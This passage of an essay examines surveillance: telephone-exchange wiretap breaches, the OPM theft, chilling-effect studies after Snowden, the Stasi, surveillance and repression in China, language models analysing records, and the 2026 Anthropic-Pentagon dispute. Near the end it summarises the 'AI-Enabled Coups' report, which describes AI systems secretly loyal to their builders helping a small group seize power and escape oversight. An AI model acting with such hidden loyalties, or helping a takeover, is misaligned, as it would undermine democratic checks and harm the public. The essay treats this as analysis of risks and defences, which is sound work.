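An operator can be honest and still lose control of its system. Prevelakis and Spinellis (2007), in *The Athens Affair*, reconstructed how intruders tapped Greek government phones during 2004 and 2005. Telephone exchanges can copy a suspect's calls to the police when a judge allows it. Vodafone Greece's exchanges had the software to do this, but the company hadn't bought the part that police would use to order taps and that would keep a record of each one.

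Shortly before the 2004 Olympics, intruders installed hidden software on the exchanges and switched the copying functions on. Whenever one of about 100 chosen phones made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy of the conversation to a prepaid mobile phone the intruders controlled. The targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and several of his ministers. Because the normal ordering system was missing, engineers had no list of taps to compare with the court orders. The intruders revealed their presence in January 2005, when they updated their software and some customers' text messages stopped arriving. Vodafone then removed the software before the authorities could trace who was listening.

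A rule on deleting old data would not have stopped the intruders, because they wanted the ability to listen to calls and didn't steal an archive. The damage came from the system's reach, since the exchanges could copy any customer's calls and whoever controlled the exchanges could choose the customer.

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handles staffing for the US government, announced that hackers had taken the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former employees and the background checks of 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. Applicants for access to government secrets fill in a long form about their relatives, foreign friends, debts, drug use and mental health so that the government can judge whether a foreign power could blackmail them. The thieves therefore learned the weaknesses that the checks were meant to guard against. About 1.8 million of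 the 21.5 million had never applied themselves and were mostly applicants' spouses or partners.

Linking the records had made them valuable, and the theft was so large because the office had kept them for so long. The office said that anyone it had checked since 2000 was very likely to be affected, including people who had left the government long before. The stolen files could also expose people who weren't in them. Chinese officials could compare the staff of the US embassy in Beijing with the stolen records of real diplomats, and suspect anyone who was missing of being a spy. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn some officers from the embassy. Little is publicly known about what the thieves did with the files, so most of the harm is feared rather than proven, but they also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, which the victims can't replace.

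A Chinese hacking group that Microsoft named Salt Typhoon later combined the two kinds of break-in. In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the group had entered the networks of large American telephone companies and may have reached the systems those companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. A 1994 law requires the companies to make such taps possible. In November the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and listened to a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information about requests made under court orders.

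A foreign intelligence service that obtains a list of FBI wiretaps can learn which of its agents the FBI has discovered and, by omission, which it hasn't. The more accurately the FBI had chosen its targets, the more useful the list would be to China. Reach and linkage both mattered, because the same companies carried everyone's calls and kept records of who was under suspicion.

The wiretap systems were only partly to blame. The hackers got into the networks through ordinary weaknesses in equipment, and telephone companies would keep call records for billing even if the police never asked for them. Police also need some way to listen to kidnappers. But the two telephone cases are strong evidence that a company that builds a way in for the police can't be sure that only the police will use it. After the intrusions, American officials advised people in sensitive positions to use messaging apps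 with end-to-end encryption, which keeps the telephone company, and therefore its wiretap system, from reading their messages.

### Registers that help people

Most population registers are never used for persecution. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden have run complete registers for around half a century, and use them to pay benefits, call people for medical checks and send out voting papers. Seltzer and Anderson, who did more than anyone to document the dangers, list ten cases of misuse or attempted misuse, six of them connected with the Holocaust. That is a small number for two centuries of censuses in dozens of countries, but the list includes only cases that historians had already studied. Seltzer and Anderson name several others that they thought worth investigating, such as South Africa under apartheid.

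The severity of the worst cases matters as well as their number. In Rwanda, one of the cases on the list, Belgian colonial officials used a register in the 1930s to fix who was Hutu and who was Tutsi, at first to favour the Tutsi. Independent Rwanda kept the register and the identity cards. In 1994 the organisers of the genocide used information from the register to plan and help carry out the killing of Tutsi, although Seltzer and Anderson say its exact role still needs research.

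Being left out of a register can be dangerous too. McConvey (2026), in *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers*, reports that millions of Afghans returning from abroad struggle to get a national identity card because it costs too much, an office is hard to reach or they lack earlier documents. Returning families badly want this card, even though it could expose a former soldier. Population data have also helped convict perpetrators of atrocities at the trials of Nazi war criminals and at the international tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia.

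These benefits are a good reason to have registers, but they seldom depend on every item a register contains. After the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from theirs and could still collect taxes and pay pensions. The choice is harder with race in the United States, where officials use census figures to enforce voting rights. Advocates for minorities have been among the strongest supporters of collecting this data, because they need it to prove discrimination. They have a strong case for collecting figures on race, but a weaker one for keeping a permanent list that links each person's race to their name and address. Laws and technical designs can keep the figures separate from people's identities, though Capt's amendment shows how quickly a legislature can remove a legal barrier.

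People who expect a register to change hands may also protect themselves by giving false information. Five of the six Afghan judges whom Human Rights Watch interviewed had concealed their profession when they applied for identity cards, because they feared that the Taliban would one day read the records. A former deputy commander in the armed forces had listed himself as a farmer.

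## How do people behave when they are watched more closely?

The Afghan judges who hid their profession were preparing for a possible future government. Monitoring by the current government can also discourage people from lawful speech and reading, even if it never misuses the records.

A more accurate system should make people hold back less if they mainly fear its mistakes. But if they hold back because they dislike being watched, even a system that made no mistakes could make a whole country more timid.

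### Fear of a mistake, or pressure to fit in

In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney traces the idea to American law during the Cold War, when the Supreme Court used it to strike down anti-communist statutes. In 1964 the Court applied it to an Alabama libel law that made critics of officials prove all their factual claims. Justice Brennan reasoned that people would withhold even true criticism because they might fail to prove it in court or be unable to afford to try.

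Frederick Schauer turned this reasoning into a general theory in *Fear, Risk, and the First Amendment* (1978). He argued that people weigh the value of a lawful act against the risk that a court will mistakenly punish them for it because of "the fallibility inherent in the legal process". As a made-up example, suppose reading an article about dirty bombs is worth £1 to a student, but she thinks it carries a one in 10,000 chance of an investigation that would cost her £20,000 in legal fees and lost work. The expected cost is £2, so she doesn't read it. If better software cuts the risk to one in 100,000, the expected cost falls to 20p, so she reads it.

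She must also hear about the improvement and believe it. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) found signs that people hold back after others in their social networks receive legal notices. So a single well-known false alarm could frighten many people who have never set one off.

Penney thinks Schauer's account is too narrow and weakly supported. He argues that people who feel watched, and aren't sure how to behave, follow whatever social norm seems to apply. Sometimes they keep quiet, but more often they say or do what they think others expect. Kaminski and Witnov had drawn a similar conclusion from social psychology in *The Conforming Effect* (2015), finding that surveillance moves people towards a group's norms even when they don't notice it happening. If the student would pay £1.50 to avoid the discomfort of being seen reading about bombs, she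 won't read the article even if the software never makes a mistake.

Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, describes other fears. A reader might worry, for example, that an official will label her a deviant or that a thief will publish her reading history. Greater accuracy would do little to prevent the theft, but deleting the history would.

Even if Schauer is right, accuracy reassures only people the operator doesn't want to punish. A dissident under a dictatorship fears being correctly identified, so better software gives her more reason to keep quiet. Greater accuracy also won't reassure the student if the police respond to it by searching much more.

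An experiment could separate the two accounts. Researchers could tell some people that a monitor wrongly reports one person in 100 and tell others that it wrongly reports one in a million, then give everyone the chance to do something lawful but awkward. If Schauer is right, the second group should do it more often. The researchers could also use an observer who cannot punish anyone. If people still held back, that would favour Penney, especially if they also began to agree more with the majority. But Penney's account is harder to disprove than Schauer's, because some norm applies to almost anything people do, so almost any change can look like conformity.

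The best-known studies didn't vary accuracy, so they provide only indirect evidence. For decades there was little good evidence of any kind. Schauer himself thought the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable", and in February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the claimants' fears were too speculative.

### Reading and searching after Snowden

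Four months later, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. They revealed the bulk collection of phone records and a programme called PRISM, which gathered data from large internet companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, but the public learned much more about it in June 2013. Researchers could therefore treat the leaks as a natural experiment and compare people's behaviour before and after.

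Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied more than 81 million visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose articles that matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a list the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell by about 19% after the June 2013 leaks about NSA surveillance, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

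Reports of the study often gave a larger figure. Keller wrote in *The Chilling Effect Is Real* that traffic had "plummeted almost 30 percent". That is roughly the immediate drop Penney found in June 2013, relative to the earlier trend, with the article on Hamas included. That article drew huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. Without it, the drop was just under 25%. Visits to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% that month, which leaves about 10 percentage points that the leaks might explain.

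Penney then took the 30 articles most likely to worry readers and compared them with articles on less sensitive subjects.

| Articles | Immediate fall in views, June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 sensitive articles on terrorism | 26% |
| Domestic security agencies | 19% |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

The size of the chilling effect depends on the comparison. It is 24 percentage points if traffic to the terrorism articles would otherwise have changed like traffic to articles about bridges, but only seven if it would have changed like traffic to articles about security agencies. Penney emphasises that the fall for the security agencies wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't prove it was smaller than the fall for terrorism. He has better evidence from correcting for the similarity between one month's traffic and the next, which reduced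 the fall for the security agencies to 7% but left the fall for terrorism at 25%.

Two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013, less than two months before the leaks, so interest in terrorism may have been unusually high that spring and then returned to normal. Comparing the terrorism articles with articles on bridges or government agencies doesn't rule this out, because a bombing would draw far more readers to the terrorism articles than to the others. Fading interest might also explain why views of the terrorism articles, which had been rising by about 41,000 a month, fell by about 26,000 a month after the leaks.

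Few of the missing readers could have been terrorists, because terrorists are too rare to account for hundreds of thousands of visits a month. The study therefore avoids a common problem in this research, the difficulty of telling whether people have given up lawful conduct or crime. It can't show where the missing readers lived, whether they found the same information elsewhere, or whether the effect lasted beyond August 2014.

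Penney doubted that fear of prosecution could fully explain the fall, because there was no evidence that anyone had been charged for reading Wikipedia. But readers could also have feared a false alarm that never reached a court, such as being put on a watchlist, and greater accuracy would ease that fear. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This was higher than he expected from their ratings of the topics' sensitivity, but below the midpoint of 3.

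Google searches better indicate what people feared. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tracked searches in eleven countries for 282 terms that had been independently rated for sensitivity. Searches for certain sensitive terms fell by 5% after the leaks, as Penney reports. The statistics blog StatsChat, in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), called the change "small but definite" and dismissed the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words as a wild exaggeration.

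Americans searched less for terms that might interest their government, but they didn't cut back on personally sensitive terms such as "escorts" and "gender reassignment", according to Priceonomics. This fits Schauer's account better than Penney's, because people who simply disliked being watched should have avoided embarrassing searches too. People in other countries did search less for the embarrassing terms. They may have been conforming, or they may have worried that a foreign spy agency could use such searches against them.

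A 5% fall could mean that millions of people each skipped an idle search, which would do little harm. It could also mean that a few people, perhaps reporters or members of a suspected minority, stopped searching for these terms altogether. The totals don't show which happened. The search data ended in December 2013, too soon to show whether people went back to their old habits once news coverage declined.

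### What people say, and what they tell a chatbot

Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) tested whether knowing about government surveillance affects what people are willing to say. She reminded some of her roughly 250 participants that the government monitors what people do online, then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State. She asked what they thought most Americans believed and how willing they would be to comment on the post or share it. Among people who had seen the reminder and thought surveillance was justified, those who expected others to disagree with them were less willing to speak.

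Neither supporting nor opposing an air strike is a crime, so fear of wrongful punishment explains this result poorly. It looks much more like conformity, similar to that of the fund managers in Prat's model who make the fashionable choice because an investor is watching. But the sample was small for a finding that depends on several conditions at once, and participants only predicted how they would respond to a hypothetical post.

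Surveys have similar limits. In 2013, 28% of the American writers who answered a survey by PEN America, a writers' organisation, said that fear of surveillance had led them to curtail or avoid certain online activities. AEI's *Fear of Speaking Out Online* describes an August 2025 survey in which 65% of Americans said they were afraid to speak freely. The most common reasons were fear of violence (42%), tension with family and friends (37%) and "being perceived in a certain way" (33%). In response to a separate question, 27% said they were afraid of punishment or retaliation by the government. Social pressure thus seems to worry more people than the state does, as Penney would expect, though a calculating person would also fear violence.

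Many people say in surveys that they care about privacy but then give their details away freely. Penney also cites an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert in which the risk that embarrassing behaviour would be exposed online did not make people behave more alike or change the value they put on privacy. Some researchers therefore expect any chilling effect to fade as people get used to surveillance.

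Monitoring may inhibit people more when they talk to AI chatbots, because they tell chatbots things they would never post or even type into a search engine. EFF, the group that analysed the number-plate searches, argues that without privacy protection people would hold back from asking how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive relationship. An older experiment gives this prediction some support. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people talk about their health to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer was running the interviewer reported less fear of opening up, and showed sadness more openly, than those who believed a person was operating it.

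The supposed operator had no power to punish anyone, so the experiment favours Penney's account. It also suggests that chatbot users may mind a human reading their conversations more than software scanning them. However, the computer in the experiment couldn't report anyone to the police, and users might be much more wary of software that could.

If an AI company announced that it had begun reporting some users to the police, researchers with access to its data could study the announcement as Penney studied the leaks. They would have to decide which of the questions people stopped asking counted as a harm. A worried patient and a would-be poisoner might both stop asking about lethal doses. The patient could die for lack of an answer, but the company may have wanted to deter the poisoner.

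### Living among informers

The best evidence of lasting harm comes from East Germany. In the 1980s about 1% of its population were secret informers for the Stasi, the state security ministry. They kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) asked whether people from places with more informers were still less trusting and poorer after Germany reunited in 1990.

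Comparing places directly could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. Each district had its own Stasi office, and these offices spied with very different intensity, while the central government in East Berlin decided nearly everything else. The neighbouring counties could therefore have had much in common except the number of informers. Lichter and colleagues also predicted each county's density of informers from the average in the rest of its district, so that purely local reasons for recruiting informers wouldn't distort the results.

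The study reports results for an increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, which was more than a third of the average density. Such an increase lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. It also made people readier to retaliate when wronged and less interested in politics. Monthly income was €84 lower, or about €1,000 a year, and the share of time people spent unemployed was 1.4 percentage points higher.

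The loss of trust came before the economic losses, which fits the explanation that distrustful people invest less in their education and start fewer businesses. The result depends on the assumption that the districts differed in little else that mattered. This is plausible because the districts could not make laws and their borders had little to do with older loyalties. But the Stasi's offices also harassed and arrested people, so Lichter and colleagues measured the effect of living under a secret police force, not just of being watched. Since 1992 East Germans have been able to read their own files, and some found reports by people they had trusted. That discovery may have caused part of the damage.

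More accurate informers would have done little to prevent this harm, because a man who faithfully reports what his friend told him in confidence betrays the friend at least as badly as one who invents something. Steinert found that where the Stasi had more spies for each person it monitored, it imprisoned fewer people and turned to quieter forms of repression, so less visible punishment doesn't mean that people are freer. Cameras and software may do less damage to friendships, because they don't give people a reason to doubt whether their friends are sincere.

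### If the police caught every offence

The harm described so far is to lawful conduct, but Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who later created the messaging app Signal, argued in *We Should All Have Something to Hide* (2013) that society also needs some room for people to break the law. Voters in Colorado and Washington State had legalised cannabis the year before. Minnesota had just legalised same-sex marriage, twelve years after a court there struck down the state's law against sodomy. Marlinspike asked how people could have decided to support these changes if nobody had ever used cannabis or lived in a same-sex relationship.

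A small change in the chance of getting caught can greatly affect people who break a law repeatedly. If the police detect 1% of offences, a couple who break a law 50 times have about a 60% chance of never being caught. If the police detect 10%, the chance falls to about 0.5%. At that rate, few couples could live together openly enough for their neighbours to see that they did no harm.

*Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), by the legal scholar Michael Rich, raises a related concern about technology that prevents an offence altogether, such as a car that won't start for a drunk driver. If technology makes a law impossible to break, people can't defy it in protest or challenge it in court after an arrest.

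But reform has often come from enforcement. In 1998 Texas police arrested two men for having sex in a private home, and their case led the Supreme Court to strike down every remaining American sodomy law in 2003. President Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that strict enforcement is the most effective way to get a bad law repealed. A law that threatens the children of judges and senators may not last long. But enforcement can lead to reform only if the police also enforce the law against powerful people and the public is free to complain about it.

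Lax enforcement has also protected people who did great harm. Police in many countries long treated domestic violence as a private matter, and their failure to punish violent husbands did not show that the laws against assault were mistaken. Abusers can silence people as effectively as a government can. Citron and Penney (2019), in *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, argue that online harassment drives women and marginalised groups off the internet and that laws against it can help them return. Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, points out that people who fear violence from a speaker say less themselves. If the police reliably traced those who send death threats, more people might speak freely even though the police were watching more.

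When many people break a law and few are punished, the police can also choose whom to punish. In Oakland, the police concentrated their drug arrests in a few poor neighbourhoods. Drug users elsewhere had the freedom that Marlinspike values, and because they were rarely arrested, they had less reason to demand a change in the law. Better detection would help only if the police used it everywhere.

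Marlinspike's argument is therefore strongest for private acts between consenting adults, and weak for threats and violence. Legislators can't protect the useful kind of lawbreaking by exempting bad laws from enforcement, because if they knew which laws were bad, they could repeal them. But they can limit surveillance inside homes without deciding which laws are bad. That limit would also protect some violent husbands, so the police would still need the power to enter when a victim calls for help.

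## Does better surveillance concentrate political power?

Self-censorship leaves a government with fewer critics, but courts, elections and rivals can still check its rulers. Surveillance could help a few rulers escape those checks by showing them whom to stop, whom to reward and whom they can do without.

### What a ruler gains from knowing more

Dictators have trouble finding their opponents because people who fear punishment pretend to be loyal. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that this ignorance protects the public. A ruler who can't tell determined opponents from mild ones has to keep everyone fairly content, usually by paying for welfare and public services. If he can identify the determined ones, arresting them may cost less than keeping everyone content.

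Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people in a town of 100,000 would organise protests if they could. The government can calm the town with benefits worth £10 a head, or £1 million. It can also detain people at a cost of £10,000 each. If only one in 100 of the people it detains is an organiser, catching all 50 costs £50 million and makes thousands of new enemies. If half are organisers, catching all 50 costs £1 million, the same as the benefits. With any greater accuracy, detention costs less than the benefits.

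Good information also lets police act before a protest begins. Xu describes a Chinese system that links a blacklist to ticket sales. If a known petitioner books a train to Beijing to complain, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip.

A ruler can also punish opponents without arrests or cameras, given an accurate list of them and a bureaucracy willing to use it. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and gave officials software to look them up. Xu cites research finding that these voters' earnings then fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

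The need for people willing to serve them has long limited rulers' power. A ruler who depends on as many informers as the Stasi did has to keep them loyal. Xu argues that digital surveillance needs fewer people, and that a ruler who can prevent protests relies less on soldiers, who might overthrow him.

### A model of preventive repression

Technology helps protesters as well as the police. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a model to work out which effect wins. A government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, meaning surveillance, censorship and other measures to stop opponents organising. This effort succeeds with probability S(r). An opposition group chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising, and if the government hasn't stopped it, it brings the government down with probability G(p). The chance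 that the government falls is therefore

[1 − S(r)] × G(p).

Better technology makes both repression and opposition easier. The government represses more when it expects more opposition, but the opposition does less when it expects more repression, because its work is more likely to be wasted. In the model, better technology therefore always increases repression, both because repression is easier and because the government expects a better-equipped opposition. The government also becomes more likely to stop the opposition before it can organise.

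Whether the government becomes safer overall depends on how much harder the opposition tries. In a simple version, S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and the two sides' costs are r²/(2t) and p²/(2t), where t is the level of technology. Each side does best by raising its effort until the added cost equals the added gain, so r = tp and p = t(1 − r). Solving these equations gives the following results.

| Technology (t) | Chance of stopping the opposition early | Opposition's effort (p) | Chance that the government falls |
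|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.40 | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.40 | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 0.24 | 1% |

Better technology endangers the government at first, but starts to protect it once t, the level of technology, passes about 0.58. Once t passes 1, the opposition also starts to give up. Even technology that helps only the opposition can make the government harder to overthrow. If the government's costs stay fixed, raising t from 1 to 4 lowers its chance of being overthrown from 25% to 16%, because it responds with much more repression. The government is still worse off once the costs of that repression are counted, so Dragu and Lupu expect dictators to block such technology when they can.

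The turning point comes from the formulas chosen for the simple version, and t has no units, so nobody can say which side of the turning point a real country is on. The prediction of more preventive repression is more robust, since it holds whether technology helps the government, the opposition or both. But it assumes that people who expect repression do less to oppose the government. The model leaves out people who join the opposition because repression angers them. It also treats the government as a single player, so it can't show whether surveillance helps a ruler against his own generals.

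### Cameras and arrests in China

The best evidence comes from China, because it introduced surveillance systems in some places before others. Xu studied the Golden Shield Project, a national police system funded mostly by the central government. Its first phase, finished in 2005, linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. About 40 of China's roughly 320 prefectures completed it on time. Xu compared changes in county budgets in those prefectures with changes elsewhere, using data from 1994 to 2007.

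Counties with the completed system increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 11.6% more than other counties did. A second method, which allows for the possibility that past spending influenced which counties finished early, gives 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits. Spending had followed similar trends in both groups before 2006. But the data cover only two years after completion, and some of the money may have gone toward fighting ordinary crime.

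Welfare spending grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance than in those without, leaving a relative shortfall of about 31 million yuan per county. Agricultural spending had a relative shortfall of about 10 million, while security spending had a relative gain of about 29 million. The welfare shortfall was larger than the security gain, so the police didn't simply take the welfare budget. This fits Xu's theory that a government with better information about its opponents has less reason to buy general goodwill.

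The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties received in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu combined the dates of these waves with a database of 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017. The cameras led to about 0.1 more detentions a year in each pilot county, a large rise on an average of 0.13. That is about 63 more known detentions a year across all the pilot counties, which is few for a country of China's size. But the database probably misses many cases, and the arrest of one organiser may prevent a large protest.

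By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests that the police had already arrested most dissidents or that people had learned to hide. The other counties may also have bought cameras, since the pilots were meant to show them the technology. Chen and Zhan similarly argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday life but that the effect fades as they get used to it.

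Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with police contracts for facial recognition. When a prefecture had about 18 more events in a quarter (one standard deviation), police purchases rose the next quarter by roughly 0.7 of a contract (0.2 of a standard deviation), against an average of 1.7. Purchases had barely risen beforehand, so the police seem to have been reacting to unrest. The police later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs, which supports the idea that such a system needs fewer people.

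It is harder to find out whether the cameras worked, because police buy them where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. They found that weather favourable to unrest led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by banks, schools and hospitals had no such effect, so the result doesn't just reflect general enthusiasm for technology. Fewer people protested, but they may have had just as many complaints. Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that AI explains most of China's political stability.

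The purchases also improved the technology. Companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, including commercial products, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Protests in one Chinese city may therefore have improved surveillance by governments elsewhere.

### Less violence, and rulers who misjudge

More precise repression can replace mass repression, which is worse. Xu cites a comparison of communist Bulgaria with Saddam Hussein's Iraq, in which Bulgaria's security service gave up mass repression once it had detailed information about individuals. That is a gain for people whom a less informed government would have beaten or imprisoned by mistake. But Dragu and Lupu warn against treating a fall in violence as a sign of greater freedom, because police violence against protesters also falls when people are unable to protest.

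Repression can also mislead the ruler. In 1988 Augusto Pinochet, confident of winning, held a referendum on extending his rule in Chile and lost. Dragu and Lupu explain that after 15 years of dictatorship, he had few ways to tell real support from fear. A ruler who punishes every complaint will hear fewer complaints, however good his surveillance equipment. But modern surveillance records what people read, buy and say to friends, which is harder to fake than public praise, and with such data Pinochet might never have held the vote.

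Courts and elections can limit the same tools. After the Snowden leaks, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, and no Chinese legislature would do the same to the Golden Shield. Dragu and Lupu point out that effective legal limits have the same effect in their model as worse technology. They make repression harder, which leads to less repression and more dissent.

But a democracy doesn't restrain every system inside it. Sania and colleagues studied six systems, including American number-plate cameras, British facial recognition vans and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. They found the same features that enable authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. For example, governments gave administrative records to law enforcement, and their systems stored traits that identified vulnerable groups. The researchers had expected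 these features to differ greatly between kinds of regime. They also found that officials often neglected human review.

Centralised systems, especially in the security services and armed forces, often escaped formal oversight. Fragmented ones spread responsibility among so many agencies and companies that nobody had to answer for them. Dividing up a system therefore doesn't guarantee that it won't be abused. Since Sania and colleagues chose six systems that were already controversial, their study can't show how common these faults are. A feature found in both London and Xinjiang may also not do the same harm in both, because Londoners can sue the police and vote against the politicians responsible.

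### Who will read all the records?

Governments could collect data cheaply long before language models existed, but people had to read it. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to watch civil rights groups and anti-war protesters, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

Suppose an analyst needs a day to read a year of one person's messages, movements and purchases. Reading the records of 100 million people would take 400,000 analysts, each working 250 days. If a language model could do the same for a dollar a person, it would cost $100 million, which a large intelligence agency could easily afford. These numbers are invented, but cheaper analysis can make old archives more dangerous even if nobody adds to them. In the earlier model of misuse, this raises M, the harm that a hostile operator could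 do.

Older software could join records that shared a name or phone number. Language models can also use what people write and how they write it. Just Security describes studies in which language models matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and inferred people's politics from texts that never mentioned politics. An analyst with no suspect in mind could ask such a system who in a dataset is likely to organise a protest.

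The answers would often be wrong. In one study that Just Security cites, five models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. Protest organisers are also rare, which would add many more false alarms. An agency that answers to a court may have to discard such guesses, but a ruler who wants to frighten people can act on them without checking.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

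American law restricts the data the government can demand more than the data it can buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of someone's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended this reasoning to much shorter periods. But federal agencies say these rulings don't apply to data they buy from brokers. US Special Operations Command, for example, bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Just Security reports that in 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying sensitive data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, that the Senate didn't take it up, and that a similar bill is pending.

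This gap in the law was central to a 2026 dispute over Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which the US military was already using on classified systems. Anthropic's contract prohibited using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop these restrictions. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon cancelled its contracts, according to an appeals court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

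The Pentagon said it didn't want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans and that doing so was already illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Its supporters also argued that its position was more democratic, because voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, says a company shouldn't embed itself in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

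Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that a promise to obey the law isn't enough when the law lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements, browsing and associations. AI could then assemble these scattered facts into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. The Pentagon's assurance therefore depends on how it defines surveillance, and according to Just Security, its definition doesn't include bought data.

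Both arguments have merit. A private veto is unaccountable power, and a company could use one for worse purposes. But it also matters that the government can't do certain things without help from people who may refuse. Congress could address both objections by deciding for itself whether agencies may buy this data and search it with AI. Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from turning to other companies, and in May it announced agreements with eight of them, including OpenAI and Google. OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, though what that ban covers also depends on how the term is defined.

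The courts have so far disagreed about how the government treated Anthropic. In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different rule. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't carry out authorised national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

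On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Whatever the court decides about the supply-chain label, agencies will still be able to buy the data unless Congress or another court stops them.

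### Could a small group seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the worry about willing helpers much further in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. Davidson and his colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's work, so that a few leaders, or even one, could take over an established democracy. The AI systems might be openly loyal to a head of government, or secretly loyal to someone who helped build them.

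Surveillance is only one part of this danger, but it would make the other parts easier to carry out. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 500 people stays secret less than 1% of the time, while one that needs 20 stays secret about 82% of the time. AI that did the work of the other 480 would remove most of the risk of exposure. AI that read officials' messages could reduce it further by finding the person most likely to talk. After a takeover, the same system could look for resistance without a large secret police whose members might change sides.

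The evidence from China supports only a small part of this argument. Police there hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, but they still employed many, and they were protecting a government that already held power. Surveillance is much more useful for keeping power than for taking it, since an outsider who can identify every general loyal to the government still has to defeat them. The greatest danger therefore comes from leaders who already control the security services and want to escape the next election or court ruling.

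A second objection is that rivals would have AI too. Courts, legislators, opposition parties and several companies could use AI to detect a plot if they had systems of similar ability. Davidson and his colleagues recommend sharing access to the most advanced systems for this reason, along with checks for secret loyalties. That defence fails if one group gets far ahead or if the government controls what everyone else may use.

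AI systems might refuse to help with a coup, as some soldiers would. But whoever controls a model's training may be able to train it to comply, and would have to change only one model instead of persuading thousands of soldiers. Records of what leaders ask their AI systems to do would be a stronger check. If someone outside the leaders' control could read them, the records could expose an order to search for disloyal judges before anyone carried it out.

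## Should AI companies watch their users more closely?

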